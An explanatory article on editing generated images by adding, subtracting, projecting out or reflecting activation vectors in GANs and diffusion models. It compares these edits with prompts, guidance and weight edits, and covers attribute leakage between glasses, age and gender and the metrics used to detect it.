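# Editing generated images by adding and subtracting activation vectors: control, leakage and limits

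## Image generators, their activations, and four ways to use a concept vector

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a written description. It computes a picture in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and turns it into a new list, called the layer's activation. Nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers stand for, but researchers have found that some directions in the space of possible activations correspond to things a person can name, such as glasses, old age, baroque painting or the cartoon dog Snoopy. Such a direction is called a concept vector or, in many papers, a steering vector. Steering means adding this vector to the activations during generation, which tends to introduce or strengthen the concept in the picture, or subtracting it, which tends to weaken or remove the concept. Steering does not change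 the model's weights, which are the parameters it learned in training.

Steering needs no retraining, and a single number, the strength, sets the size of the edit. According to *DreamReader* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for studying text-to-image models, steering has been used to adapt style, erase unwanted concepts, control attributes and reduce bias. How well it works for any of these depends on whether the image changes gradually as the strength increases, and on whether anything other than the concept changes too.

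### Two kinds of generator

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the generator or from a collection of photographs. Both improve until, ideally, the generator's images pass for photographs. After training, only the generator is used to make images. It takes a new list of random numbers and runs once from its first layer to its last, so each image involves one round of activations. A researcher can add a vector to the random input because it is itself a list of numbers.

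A diffusion model starts from an array of pure noise and removes the noise over a series of denoising steps, often a few dozen, though distilled versions such as SDXL-Turbo need only one to four. At each step, the same network takes the partly denoised array and the prompt and predicts the noise that remains. A fixed rule subtracts part of that prediction, and the next step starts from the result. In Stable Diffusion and related models, the array is a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

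The network inside a diffusion model usually has one of two designs. A U-Net, as in Stable Diffusion XL, shrinks the array to a coarse summary and then enlarges it. A diffusion transformer, as in FLUX, cuts the array into patches and processes them as a sequence. In many diffusion models, the text enters through cross-attention layers. For each patch of the image, a cross-attention layer computes a vector from the words of the prompt and adds it to the network's current vector for that patch. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, steer these outputs, arguing that text enters the models they study only through these layers. A model with N cross-attention layers and T denoising steps therefore has N × T places to intervene, each with one activation per patch.

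### Prompts, guidance and weight edits

Steering resembles several other ways of changing a generated picture, and the differences matter when comparing results. The simplest alternative is to rewrite the prompt, for example from "a man" to "a man with glasses". This changes the model's input without directly altering its computation. It also gives only coarse control, since a user can write "an angry man" or "a furious man" but can't adjust the prompt continuously between those two levels of anger.

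Guidance is a closer relative. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single diffusion model to predict the noise both with a condition, such as a class label, and without one, simply by dropping the condition at random during training. In a text-to-image model the condition is the prompt. When the model generates, it makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

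$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - w\,\epsilon(\text{no prompt})$$

Here ε is a noise prediction and w is the guidance strength. The formula takes the prediction with the prompt and adds w times the difference that the prompt makes. A larger w produces pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. Guidance resembles steering. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, shows that if the predictor is locally linear in the numerical encoding of the prompt, this difference acts as a direction towards the prompt and w as the length of the step. But guidance changes the network's finished output, while steering changes what the layers compute before it.

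A negative prompt uses the same formula but replaces the empty prompt with a text such as "glasses", so the sampler subtracts a prediction of glasses. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, traced the effect in Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. When "glasses" was in the positive prompt, the model's attention for that word settled on the woman's head within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, this took until the eighth, because the two predictions influence each other only through the subtraction, and attention for the negative prompt can't settle on a face until one has appeared. Applying the negative prompt in the first three steps only could even reverse its effect, producing glasses in a picture that would otherwise have had none. Ban and colleagues suggest that subtracting an object-shaped pattern from a plain background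 leaves an object-shaped pattern there, just as adding it would, and later steps then fill it in. They removed objects more cleanly by applying the negative prompt in the middle of the process.

Guidance and steering can overlap. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) subtracts the negative prompt from the features inside the attention layers instead of from the noise predictions, then limits the size of those features so that they stay within the range the model normally produces. This changes activations, but the direction comes from a second prompt that runs alongside the first, while a concept vector exists before generation starts and works on any prompt.

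Finally, a weight edit changes the model's parameters, either through further training or by calculating new values directly with a formula. It affects every image the model generates afterward, and undoing it requires a copy of the old weights, whereas steering can be undone by no longer adding the vector.

### Building a concept vector from pairs of prompts

The usual recipe is short. Gaintseva and colleagues illustrate it in *CASteer* with the prompts "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man", which differ only in the concept. They generate an image from each and record the output of every cross-attention layer at every step. For each layer and step they average over the patches of the image, so that the position of things in the picture drops out. Then they subtract the average without the concept from the average with it and scale the result to length 1:

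$$s = \frac{m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}}{\lVert m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}} \rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands, and the averages were (7, 2) with baroque style and (4, 2) without. The difference is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives the concept vector (1, 0). *CASteer* prints a formula that divides by the square of the length, which must be a slip, because the later steps of the method rely on the vector having length 1. The printed formula would give (1/3, 0), and an operation meant to remove the whole concept would remove only a ninth of it.

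A single pair of prompts makes a poor vector because the two pictures of a man may also differ in his pose or the colour of the wall, and the vector will include those differences. Averaging over many pairs cancels the differences that vary by chance. Gaintseva and colleagues use 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity. More pairs don't remove features that regularly accompany the concept. If the model gives nearly every baroque portrait a dark background, for example, darkness becomes part of the baroque vector.

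A concept vector can also serve as a detector. The dot product of an activation with the vector (multiply the numbers pairwise and add up) measures how far the activation extends in the concept's direction. For Snoopy in Stable Diffusion XL, *CASteer* maps these values over three pictures at the first denoising step. They are high in the patches that will become Snoopy, and low everywhere in a picture of Pikachu and in one of an ordinary dog. Three pictures are too few to measure how reliable the detector is, but they show why a researcher might use each activation's dot product to set how much to subtract.

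### Four operations

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, defines the concept vector the same way and describes ways to use it. The vector is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. Here, h is an activation, s is the concept vector, α is the strength and ⟨h, s⟩ is the dot product of h and s.

- Addition: h + αs
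- Fixed subtraction: h − αs
- Projection removal: h − ⟨h, s⟩s
- Reflection: h − 2⟨h, s⟩s

Let s = (1, 0), so the first number of an activation measures the concept and the second stands for everything else in the picture. The table shows each operation applied to an activation that contains the concept, one that lacks it, and one whose first number is slightly negative.

| Activation h | Add 2s | Subtract 5s | Projection removal | Reflection |
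|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (−2, 4) | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | (−5, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−1, 4) | (1, 4) | (−6, 4) | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |

Fixed subtraction overshoots in the first row, where the activation held 3 units of the concept and the edit subtracted 5, leaving −2. A strength of 3 would have been exact here, but the right strength varies between prompts and between patches. The second row is worse because the concept was absent and the edit still subtracted 5. An editor who uses one fixed strength everywhere can expect damage in pictures, and in parts of pictures, that had nothing to do with the concept.

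Projection removal subtracts as much of the concept as the activation contains, so it subtracts 3 units where there are 3 and none where there are none. Reflection subtracts twice as much, so 3 becomes −3. This preserves the activation's length. If the first coordinate measures the concept and the second measures everything else, reflection turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), and both have length 5. Projection removal leaves (0, 4), which has length 4. If a later layer rescales activations to a standard length, "everything else" stays at 4/5 of that length after reflection but grows to all of it after projection removal. Gaintseva and colleagues say they use reflection in all the erasure experiments of *CASteer* because it preserves length. They call the multiplier β, with β = 1 for projection removal and β = 2 for reflection, and find that values below 2 suppress the concept less.

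The third row shows a drawback of reflection, which can add the concept where it was absent. An activation of (−1, 4) points mildly away from the concept, and reflection turns it into (1, 4), which points toward it. *CASteer* has a clipped variant that avoids this by subtracting only in patches where the dot product is positive.

All of this assumes that a value of 0 means the concept is absent, which may not be true in a real network. *MidSteer* proves that, among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant vector, projection removal is the smallest change that leaves no linear trace of the concept. The proof assumes that activations average to zero and that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real activations are correlated, and the MidSteer method corrects for this.

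Projection removal and reflection can also be done as weight edits if the layer ends in multiplication by a weight matrix W, as the cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion XL do. Removal multiplies the activation by the fixed matrix I − ss<sup>T</sup>, and reflection by I − 2ss<sup>T</sup>, where I is the identity matrix. For removal, an engineer can therefore store (I − ss<sup>T</sup>)W in place of W, and the same works for reflection. This produces the same images as steering during generation and adds no generation time. Each layer must use the same vector at every denoising step. Gaintseva and colleagues get such vectors by building them in the one-step SDXL-Turbo and using them in the full model. The clipped variant cannot be stored this way because its effect depends on the sign of the dot product.

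### Leakage, and the scores that are supposed to detect it

Leakage is a change in any attribute other than the one the edit is meant to change. If adding glasses to a face also turns the hair grey, the grey hair is leakage, though it wouldn't be if the edit were meant to make the person look older. One cause is overlap between concept vectors. Suppose the vector for glasses is (1, 0) and the vector for age is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so adding 2 units of glasses also adds 1.2 units of age. Researchers call such a pair of attributes entangled.

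*Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) defines leakage in terms of objects and regions. An edit can spill into parts of the picture that the instructions don't mention, or from one edited object into another. For example, turning a yellow bell pepper into a red pumpkin can make the golden apple beside it look like a pumpkin. This definition suits still lifes but is less useful for portraits, where glasses, age and gender all appear in the same face.

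Detecting leakage requires comparing the edited picture with a reference. In a diffusion model, the natural choice is the unedited picture generated from the same starting noise. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same starting noise for a series of images whose prompts differ in a single attribute phrase, so their activations keep much of the same layout, identity and background. People could compare the pairs and list the differences, but with thousands of pictures, most studies use automatic scores instead.

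**CLIP score** measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks, trained on 400 million captioned images, that turn an image and a text into vectors that lie close together when the two match. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5. The cosines in practice were between roughly 0 and 0.4, and the factor stretches this range towards 1. Other papers multiply the cosine by 100 instead, so the same picture may score 0.75 in one table and 30 in another. After an edit that removes Snoopy, the score for "Snoopy" should fall, and pictures of other characters should keep their scores for their own names.

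The score is decent at recognising objects. A true caption scored higher than a copy with one noun phrase swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", in 87.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The score is much weaker on single attributes, which is where leakage mostly happens. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, used it to pick out photographs with a given attribute from a labelled set of celebrity faces. Accuracy was 0.798, but this figure is raised by correct rejections, since most attributes are absent from most faces. The F1 score, which ignores correct rejections, was 0.575. Since they picked exactly as many photographs as truly had the attribute, on average more than four in ten picks were wrong. *Semantic Similarity Score for Measuring Visual Similarity at Semantic Level* (2024) adds that CLIP score treats a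 text much like a bag of words, with little regard for how the words relate. A score for one text also doesn't measure attributes that the text leaves out.

**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image classifier called Inception converts each image into a list of features. FID then summarises each set by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its features, as if they followed a bell curve in many dimensions, and computes

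$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the idea back to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet on the distance between probability laws. Studies of steering use FID in two ways that are easy to confuse. Against a set of real photographs, a low value suggests that the steered model still makes realistic pictures. Against the unsteered model's own pictures of some unrelated subject, a low value suggests that the edit left that subject alone. Only the comparison with the unsteered model bears directly on leakage.

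FID compares only the means and covariances of image features, so it can rate very different sets of images as close. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from noise and adjusted 512 images until their feature mean and covariance matched those of a reference set of photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs outside the reference set. Steering a model would not produce this result by accident, but Kim and colleagues found a more ordinary failure. They took two sets of 30,000 face photographs and gradually mixed edited faces into one of them, all with makeup or all with bangs. The existing metrics stayed flat as the share of edited faces grew. FID over many images can therefore stay low even when one attribute has changed systematically, as happens with leakage, when a concept vector also changes a second attribute.

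FID values also depend on the number of images. In one of Chen's comparisons, two sets of real images from the same source had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 1.99 with 25,000. Chance affects FID too. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred generators with different random seeds, and they advise treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Most of that variation came from retraining, which steering does not involve, so two steered versions of one model may be somewhat easier to tell apart. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed that the features used to compute FID are closely tied to the object categories on which Inception was trained, and that matching the mix of categories between two sets lowers FID substantially without improving the pictures.

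**LPIPS** compares two individual images, so it is the natural score for a picture before and after an edit. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, LPIPS passes both images through an image classifier and takes the difference between their activations at several layers, weighted by learned factors that bring the result closer to human judgement. It then averages over the area of the image and sums over the layers. Because of the averaging, a change confined to a few patches, such as a new earring or a different eye colour, barely moves the total. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) similarly warns that LPIPS can be low even when a small detail that matters for the task is distorted. LPIPS also doesn't distinguish the requested change from leakage. If the request is to add glasses, a portrait that gains only glasses may have the same LPIPS as one that gets a new background and no glasses.

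Alongside their makeup experiment, Kim and colleagues proposed a more direct check, which measures the strength of each attribute in every image and compares the distributions, first for single attributes and then for pairs. To show that the pairs are necessary, they assembled sets of 10,000 photographs with identical numbers of men, women and eyeglasses. In some sets only men wore glasses, and in another only women did. The single-attribute divergence was almost the same whether or not the glasses had moved from men to women (1.52 against 1.51), but the divergence for the pair "men and eyeglasses" rose from 5.68 to 251.34 when they had. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) keeps both measures but replaces the underlying attribute score.

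Another approach is to question a vision-language model, a system that takes an image and answers in words. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image looks like a pencil sketch. This method also misses some failures, because the answer is still yes when an edit replaces the whole scene with a pencil sketch of something else. The paper therefore compares steering methods only at equal amounts of overall change to the image. Its own method beat the alternatives at every level of change, with the largest margin at the smallest level.

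## Glasses, age and gender in face generators

Researchers were adding and subtracting concept vectors in face generators several years before diffusion models became common. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced a GAN design called DCGAN and trained one version on about 350,000 faces from the web. Work on language had already shown that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen", and they tried the same with pictures. They averaged three random inputs that had produced smiling women, did the same for women and for men with neutral expressions, and computed

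$$\text{smiling woman} - \text{neutral woman} + \text{neutral man}$$

From this new input, the generator produced a smiling man. A similar calculation transferred glasses from a man to a woman. The results were unstable when each concept was represented by one input instead of three. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a blur of overlapping faces. Radford and colleagues also subtracted the average input for faces looking one way from the average for faces looking the other way. Adding this "turn" vector to random inputs rotated the heads, and varying its strength gave continuous control over how far they turned.

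The evidence for all this was a few sets of pictures, and nobody measured what else had changed. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile sum on Progressive GAN, a later model with much higher resolution, and also judged the result by eye.

These vectors act on the generator's input, before the first layer, so they are not steering in the strict sense. Radford and colleagues also tried one edit at a deeper layer. They drew boxes around 52 windows in generated pictures of bedrooms and used them to find the 200 feature maps (grids of activations, one for each pattern) that indicated a window in the second-highest convolutional layer. When they switched those maps off, new bedrooms mostly had no windows. Some had doors or mirrors instead, and the pictures looked somewhat worse.

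### The smile vector that changed gender

*Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) used labelled photographs instead of hand-picked examples. An encoder, a second network trained alongside the generator, converted each photograph into an input vector. Each attribute's vector was the mean for all photographs with the attribute minus the mean for all those without it, which is now the standard method. The paper warned that this would cause problems for attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

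In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed a smile vector from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and set up an online service that added smiles to pictures or removed them. Removing a smile also made the face more masculine. By the counts in White's table, about 40% of the men in CelebA smile, compared with 53% of everyone else. (White's text gives 42% and 58%, but these are the shares of men and of everyone else in the collection.) Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones, so the difference between the two groups' averages partly reflects gender.

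A made-up example with glasses and age shows how this works. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for a face with glasses and 0 for one without, and the second is 1 for an old face and 0 for a young one. The two axes are perpendicular, so nothing in the space itself links the attributes. But suppose 70% of the people who wear glasses are old, compared with 40% of those who don't. The average wearer is then at (1, 0.7) and the average non-wearer at (0, 0.4), so the "glasses" vector is

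$$(1,\ 0.7) - (0,\ 0.4) = (1,\ 0.3)$$

Subtracting the glasses vector removes the glasses but also lowers the age coordinate by 0.3. An old wearer at (1, 1) moves to (0, 0.7), and a young wearer at (1, 0) moves to (0, −0.3), which is younger than any face in the data.

White fixed this by repeating some of the photographs until smiling was as common among men as among everyone else. In the example, if half of each group were old, the averages would be (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and their difference would be (1, 0). The gender change disappeared from the pictures White shows. Radford had avoided the problem by comparing smiling women with women with neutral expressions, so gender cancelled out.

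Balancing also separated smiling from having an open mouth, although three quarters of the smiling faces in CelebA have open mouths and fewer than a quarter of the others do. But balancing requires a label for the second attribute. When White used the label "blurry" to build a vector for sharpening pictures, the vector also brightened them, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA had tended to call dark photographs blurry. Balancing could not correct this because CelebA has no label for brightness. White instead ran a set of photographs through a blur filter and subtracted the average of the originals from the average of the blurred copies. Both averages came from the same photographs, so everything except the blur cancelled. *CASteer* applies the same idea to pairs of prompts that differ in one phrase.

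### InterFaceGAN: a plane for each attribute

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) used a different method, InterFaceGAN, to find their directions in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. It needs a trained generator and a classifier that scores faces for smile, age, gender, glasses and pose.

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random inputs and score each one. The number is large partly because Progressive GAN seldom produces glasses.
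2. For each attribute, take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and set 30% of them aside for testing.
3. With the inputs of the remaining faces, fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. The inputs have 512 numbers, so this "plane" has 511 dimensions.
4. Take the normal **n**, the direction of length 1 perpendicular to the plane, and edit a face by changing its input z to z + α**n**.

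The planes in Progressive GAN put at least 95% of the test faces on the correct side. On the 480,000 faces with less extreme scores, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. Some of the errors may come from faces that are hard to classify, such as those of middle-aged people.

The edits were gradual. Heads turned smoothly even though the plane for pose had come from only two classes, left and right. But when Shen and colleagues pushed faces more than about 5 units from a plane, the pictures no longer showed the same person. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from any given plane.

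They then compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between the directions | Correlation in the generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Smile and pose were almost perpendicular to everything else. The two columns are similar because Progressive GAN draws its inputs from a bell curve that has the same shape in every direction, so an input's positions along perpendicular directions are independent. If attribute scores were linear in the input, the correlation between two attributes would equal the cosine between their directions. A generator with perpendicular directions for age and glasses would then give glasses to old and young people equally often, unlike its training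 photographs. The overlap in this input space therefore comes from imitating the photographs accurately. In *InterFaceGAN*, an extended version of the study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the correlations in the training photographs were close to those in the generated faces.

The extended version also measured leakage directly, by editing 2,000 faces and rescoring them with a classifier. In Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the male score by 0.37 on average, more than the glasses score (0.24), and raised the age score by 0.19. Making a face older raised the glasses score by only 0.08. The cosine between the glasses and age vectors is the same whichever attribute is edited, so it can't predict this difference.

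### Conditional manipulation

To edit one attribute while keeping another fixed, Shen and colleagues use projection removal on the directions themselves, removing the second from the first:

$$\mathbf{n}_1 - (\mathbf{n}_1 \cdot \mathbf{n}_2)\,\mathbf{n}_2$$

Shen and colleagues call this conditional manipulation, and researchers later used the same kind of correction in diffusion models. In the example above, the glasses vector is (1, 0.3) and the age direction is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.3, so the corrected vector is (1, 0.3) − 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). The correction slightly weakens each step's effect on glasses. Shen and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.38 between the age and glasses directions, so a step along the corrected direction should raise the glasses score 1 − 0.38² = 0.86 times as much as before.

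In their pictures, ageing a woman's face along the original age direction tended to turn her into a man. When they subtracted the gender direction from it, she aged as a woman. They also added glasses while holding age and gender fixed, but this did not protect other features, and in one face the hair merged with the background.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the direction it subtracts. Suppose the age vector in the example were also a difference of averages, and half the people wore glasses. Then 64% of the old people and 33% of the young would wear glasses, and the age vector would be about (0.3, 1). Subtracting the perpendicular vector (1, −0.3) would remove the glasses but add 0.3 of age, so the leakage would change sign without becoming smaller. Fitted planes avoid this error. In the example, the boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between wearers and non-wearers,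 and its normal is (1, 0) whatever share of each group is old.

### StyleGAN's two spaces

StyleGAN has a second space in which attributes need not overlap. An eight-layer mapping network turns the random input, a list of 512 numbers in a space called Z, into another list of 512 numbers in a space called W. The layers that build the picture receive the numbers from W. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain the advantage with a training set that contains no long-haired men. The inputs in Z follow a fixed distribution and each must give a plausible face, so Z can't have a region for long-haired men. The mapping from Z to the picture has to curve to close that gap. W has no fixed distribution, so it can leave the region empty and keep hair length and masculinity on straight axes.

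Karras and colleagues tested this by fitting a plane for each of 40 attributes and measuring how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the plane a face was on. Their combined score is 1 if no uncertainty remains, and higher values are worse. It was 10.78 for the input space of a traditional generator and 3.79 for W.

When Shen and colleagues applied InterFaceGAN to StyleGAN, small edits in Z and W looked much the same, but large ones were cleaner in W. For example, a large change of age also altered hair length and face shape in Z but not in W. Although nearly all the directions in W were perpendicular to each other, making a face older still tended to add glasses. In the 2020 version of the paper, aging faces raised the glasses score by 0.32 in Z and 0.20 in W. Conditional manipulation could remove the unwanted glasses in Z but had almost no effect in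 W, because the age direction there had almost no projection on the glasses direction to subtract.

### Perpendicular directions that still leak

Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, objected mainly that InterFaceGAN could add glasses to an ageing face even after the editor had made the age and glasses directions perpendicular. They suggested two causes, bias in the training photographs, where older people wear glasses more often, and the use of one fixed direction per attribute for every face. Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023), in *GANalyzer*, found that imbalances in attributes persisted in later models. Of about 100,000 faces from StyleGAN3, more than 77% looked happy and about 3% looked angry.

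A fixed direction would be enough if the rest of the network were linear, but the layers between W and the picture are not. Suppose x is a face's position along the glasses direction and y its position along the age direction, with y = 0 for average age. Suppose also that for faces older than average, the later layers give the finished picture glasses of strength

$$G = x + \tfrac{1}{4}y^2$$

Near y = 0, age hardly affects glasses. A step of 0.2 in y adds 0.01 to G, so someone who measures the directions there will find them perpendicular. A step of 2 adds 1, as much as moving one unit along the glasses direction. G grows fastest in the direction (1, y/2), which is (1, 0) at average age but (1, 1) at y = 2. We can therefore predict little about a longer edit from finding the directions perpendicular at one point. This fits the observation that small edits in StyleGAN looked clean and large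 ones did not.

Han and colleagues responded by computing new directions for each face. They run the picture through an attribute classifier and work backwards through the generator to find the change in W that would raise the classifier's score fastest. After a small step, they compute the direction again. At y = 2 in the example, the glasses direction would be (1, 1). Removing the part of the age direction (0, 1) that lies along it leaves (−0.5, 0.5). Moving that way makes the face older and lowers x just enough to keep G constant.

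In practice, they mixed these local directions with InterFaceGAN's fixed ones. For the target attribute, the one they wanted to change, the best mixture was three parts fixed to one part local. For the attribute they wanted to protect, they used only the local direction. To compare mixtures, they plotted the share of faces that kept the protected attribute against the share in which the target attribute changed, and measured the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. Fixed directions alone scored 0.866, and the chosen mixture scored 0.903.

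One hundred people also judged the edits, marking each one that looked natural, made the requested change and preserved the protected attribute. They accepted 69.7% of the edits made with the new method's local directions and 62.1% of those from InterFaceGAN. The gap was widest when the edit changed gender and had to preserve the expression (76.4% against 51.9%).

Naveh and Hel-Or (2022), in *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space*, gave each attribute a group of directions instead of one, because a face can look older through wrinkles or grey hair. During training, they penalised overlap between the groups. They also transferred attributes from one generated face to another and penalised unrequested changes in the resulting picture's classifier scores. Because this second penalty applies to the finished picture, it can catch leakage that arises in the later layers. Their method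 used linear edits, though they noted that non-linear ones generally performed better.

### Single channels in StyleGAN2

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, moved the edit from W to a later stage of the network. Each layer of StyleGAN2 converts the vector from W into style parameters, one per channel, which control how strongly each channel contributes to the layer's computation. A generator of 1,024 × 1,024 pixel portraits has 9,088 of these parameters, which they collectively call StyleSpace. Changing one style parameter affects a single channel in a single layer, instead of the many channels in every layer affected by changing one number in W.

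The spaces differ in how far each coordinate carries information about only one attribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75.

To find the channel for an attribute, they start from a difference of averages, like White's smile vector. They compare the mean style parameters of faces with the attribute to the mean over all generated faces, and rank the channels by how large and consistent the difference is. But they edit only one of the top channels and ignore the rest of the difference, including the small shifts from correlated attributes. For some attributes, 10 to 30 example faces were enough, while InterFaceGAN had used 10,000 at each extreme.

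Wu and colleagues checked the top 30 channels for each of 26 attributes by eye. For 16 attributes, including glasses and gender, they found at least one channel that seemed to control the attribute alone, although they noted that the earrings channel was still entangled with gender. They found no such channel for "young", but there were separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, so an editor could make a face look older by adding wrinkles and grey hair without glasses. Someone who asks for an older face may well want grey hair, so that change may not count as leakage. It is harder to decide whether linked changes count as leakage when they involve gender and ethnicity.

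They measured leakage with a score called Attribute Dependency. To compare methods at equal strength, they edited each face until the classifier score for the requested attribute had changed by a set amount, then recorded how much the scores for the other attributes had changed, each in units of its usual spread. They tested gender, grey hair and lipstick, the three attributes for which all the methods had a direction, but not glasses or age. Single channels leaked less than InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, a method that finds directions without labels, at every strength they tried. In the accompanying pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles and GANSpace's aged the rest of the face.

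Attribute Dependency relies on classifiers, which can be entangled too. Wu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on real photographs may recognise lipstick on a woman but miss it on a man. They therefore used changes in the score instead of the score itself. They also regenerated the same faces with slightly different fine detail to see how much the scores varied by chance. Neither precaution fully solves the problem, because a classifier that has learned that people with glasses are usually men could raise its male score when glasses are added, even if the face stays the same. Some of the gender change recorded in InterFaceGAN's re-scoring test may therefore have come from the classifier.

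## Edits at the bottleneck layer of a diffusion model

A GAN generates the whole picture from one short list of numbers, so that list is an obvious place to make an edit. A diffusion model has no such list and instead produces a new noisy image, as large as the picture, at every denoising step. Changing the starting noise to match a text description tends to distort the picture or produce the wrong edit. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for a better place to make edits inside the network.

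Kwon and colleagues edited activations at the bottleneck, the narrowest layer of the U-Net, and called the space of these activations h-space. In a model that makes 256 × 256 pixel faces, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid of patches with 512 numbers each, or 32,768 in total. That is a sixth as many numbers as in the picture but 64 times as many as in StyleGAN's input, and the model computes new ones at every step. When they tried other layers, edits at the first six had hardly any visible effect, and edits well past the bottleneck caused severe artefacts.

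*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) gives some support for editing at the bottleneck. It used probes, simple models trained to predict attributes from activations, to compare how attributes overlap in the network with how they overlap for people. Where the two differed at the bottleneck, the network more often separated attributes that people link than linked attributes that people separate. At the output layer, it far more often linked attributes that people separate. But a probe shows only that an attribute can be predicted from the activations, and editing that attribute could still change others.

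### Asyrp: shifting half of each step

Kwon and colleagues named their editing method Asyrp, for "asymmetric reverse process". It modifies a standard sampler called DDIM, which contains no randomness. At step t, the network predicts the noise ε in the current image x<sub>t</sub>. The sampler uses ε to estimate the clean image, P<sub>t</sub>, and then adds back a slightly smaller amount of noise, D<sub>t</sub>:

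$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$$

$$P_t = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

Steps count down to 0, and α rises from almost 0 for pure noise to almost 1 for the finished picture.

Suppose an edit changes the predicted noise by Δ, at a step where α goes from 0.495 to 0.5. The P<sub>t</sub> term changes by −0.714Δ and the D<sub>t</sub> term by +0.707Δ. The total change is −0.007Δ, so about 99% of the edit cancels. Asyrp avoids this by computing ε twice, with and without the shift at the bottleneck. It uses the shifted prediction in P<sub>t</sub> and the original one in D<sub>t</sub>, so the full −0.714Δ remains.

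Shifting both terms can edit a picture, although Kwon and colleagues concluded that it cannot. They showed that adding random noise to both left a face looking the same. But the predicted noise enters each step through the same small factor, −0.007 in the example, and the model still builds a picture from it over many steps. A shift in a consistent direction can add up in the same way. Classifier-free guidance also works by changing both terms. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) found that edits in h-space work without the asymmetry too. Asyrp isn't needed for editing, but it makes a given shift much stronger, about a hundred times stronger per step in the example.

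### Learning a smile from two phrases

Asyrp learns its shifts from pairs of texts, such as "face" and "smiling face". Subtracting CLIP's vector for the first text from its vector for the second gives a direction. CLIP also converts the predicted clean images with and without the shift into vectors. Training rewards a shift that moves the image's vector in the same direction as the text's, and penalises differences between the two images' pixels.

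In the standard version of Asyrp, a small two-layer network takes the current bottleneck activation and the step number and computes the shift. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed. Training the network on 1,000 pictures took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. The shift can differ between pictures and between steps, so this version doesn't add one fixed concept vector. Kwon and colleagues obtained fixed vectors afterward by averaging the shifts.

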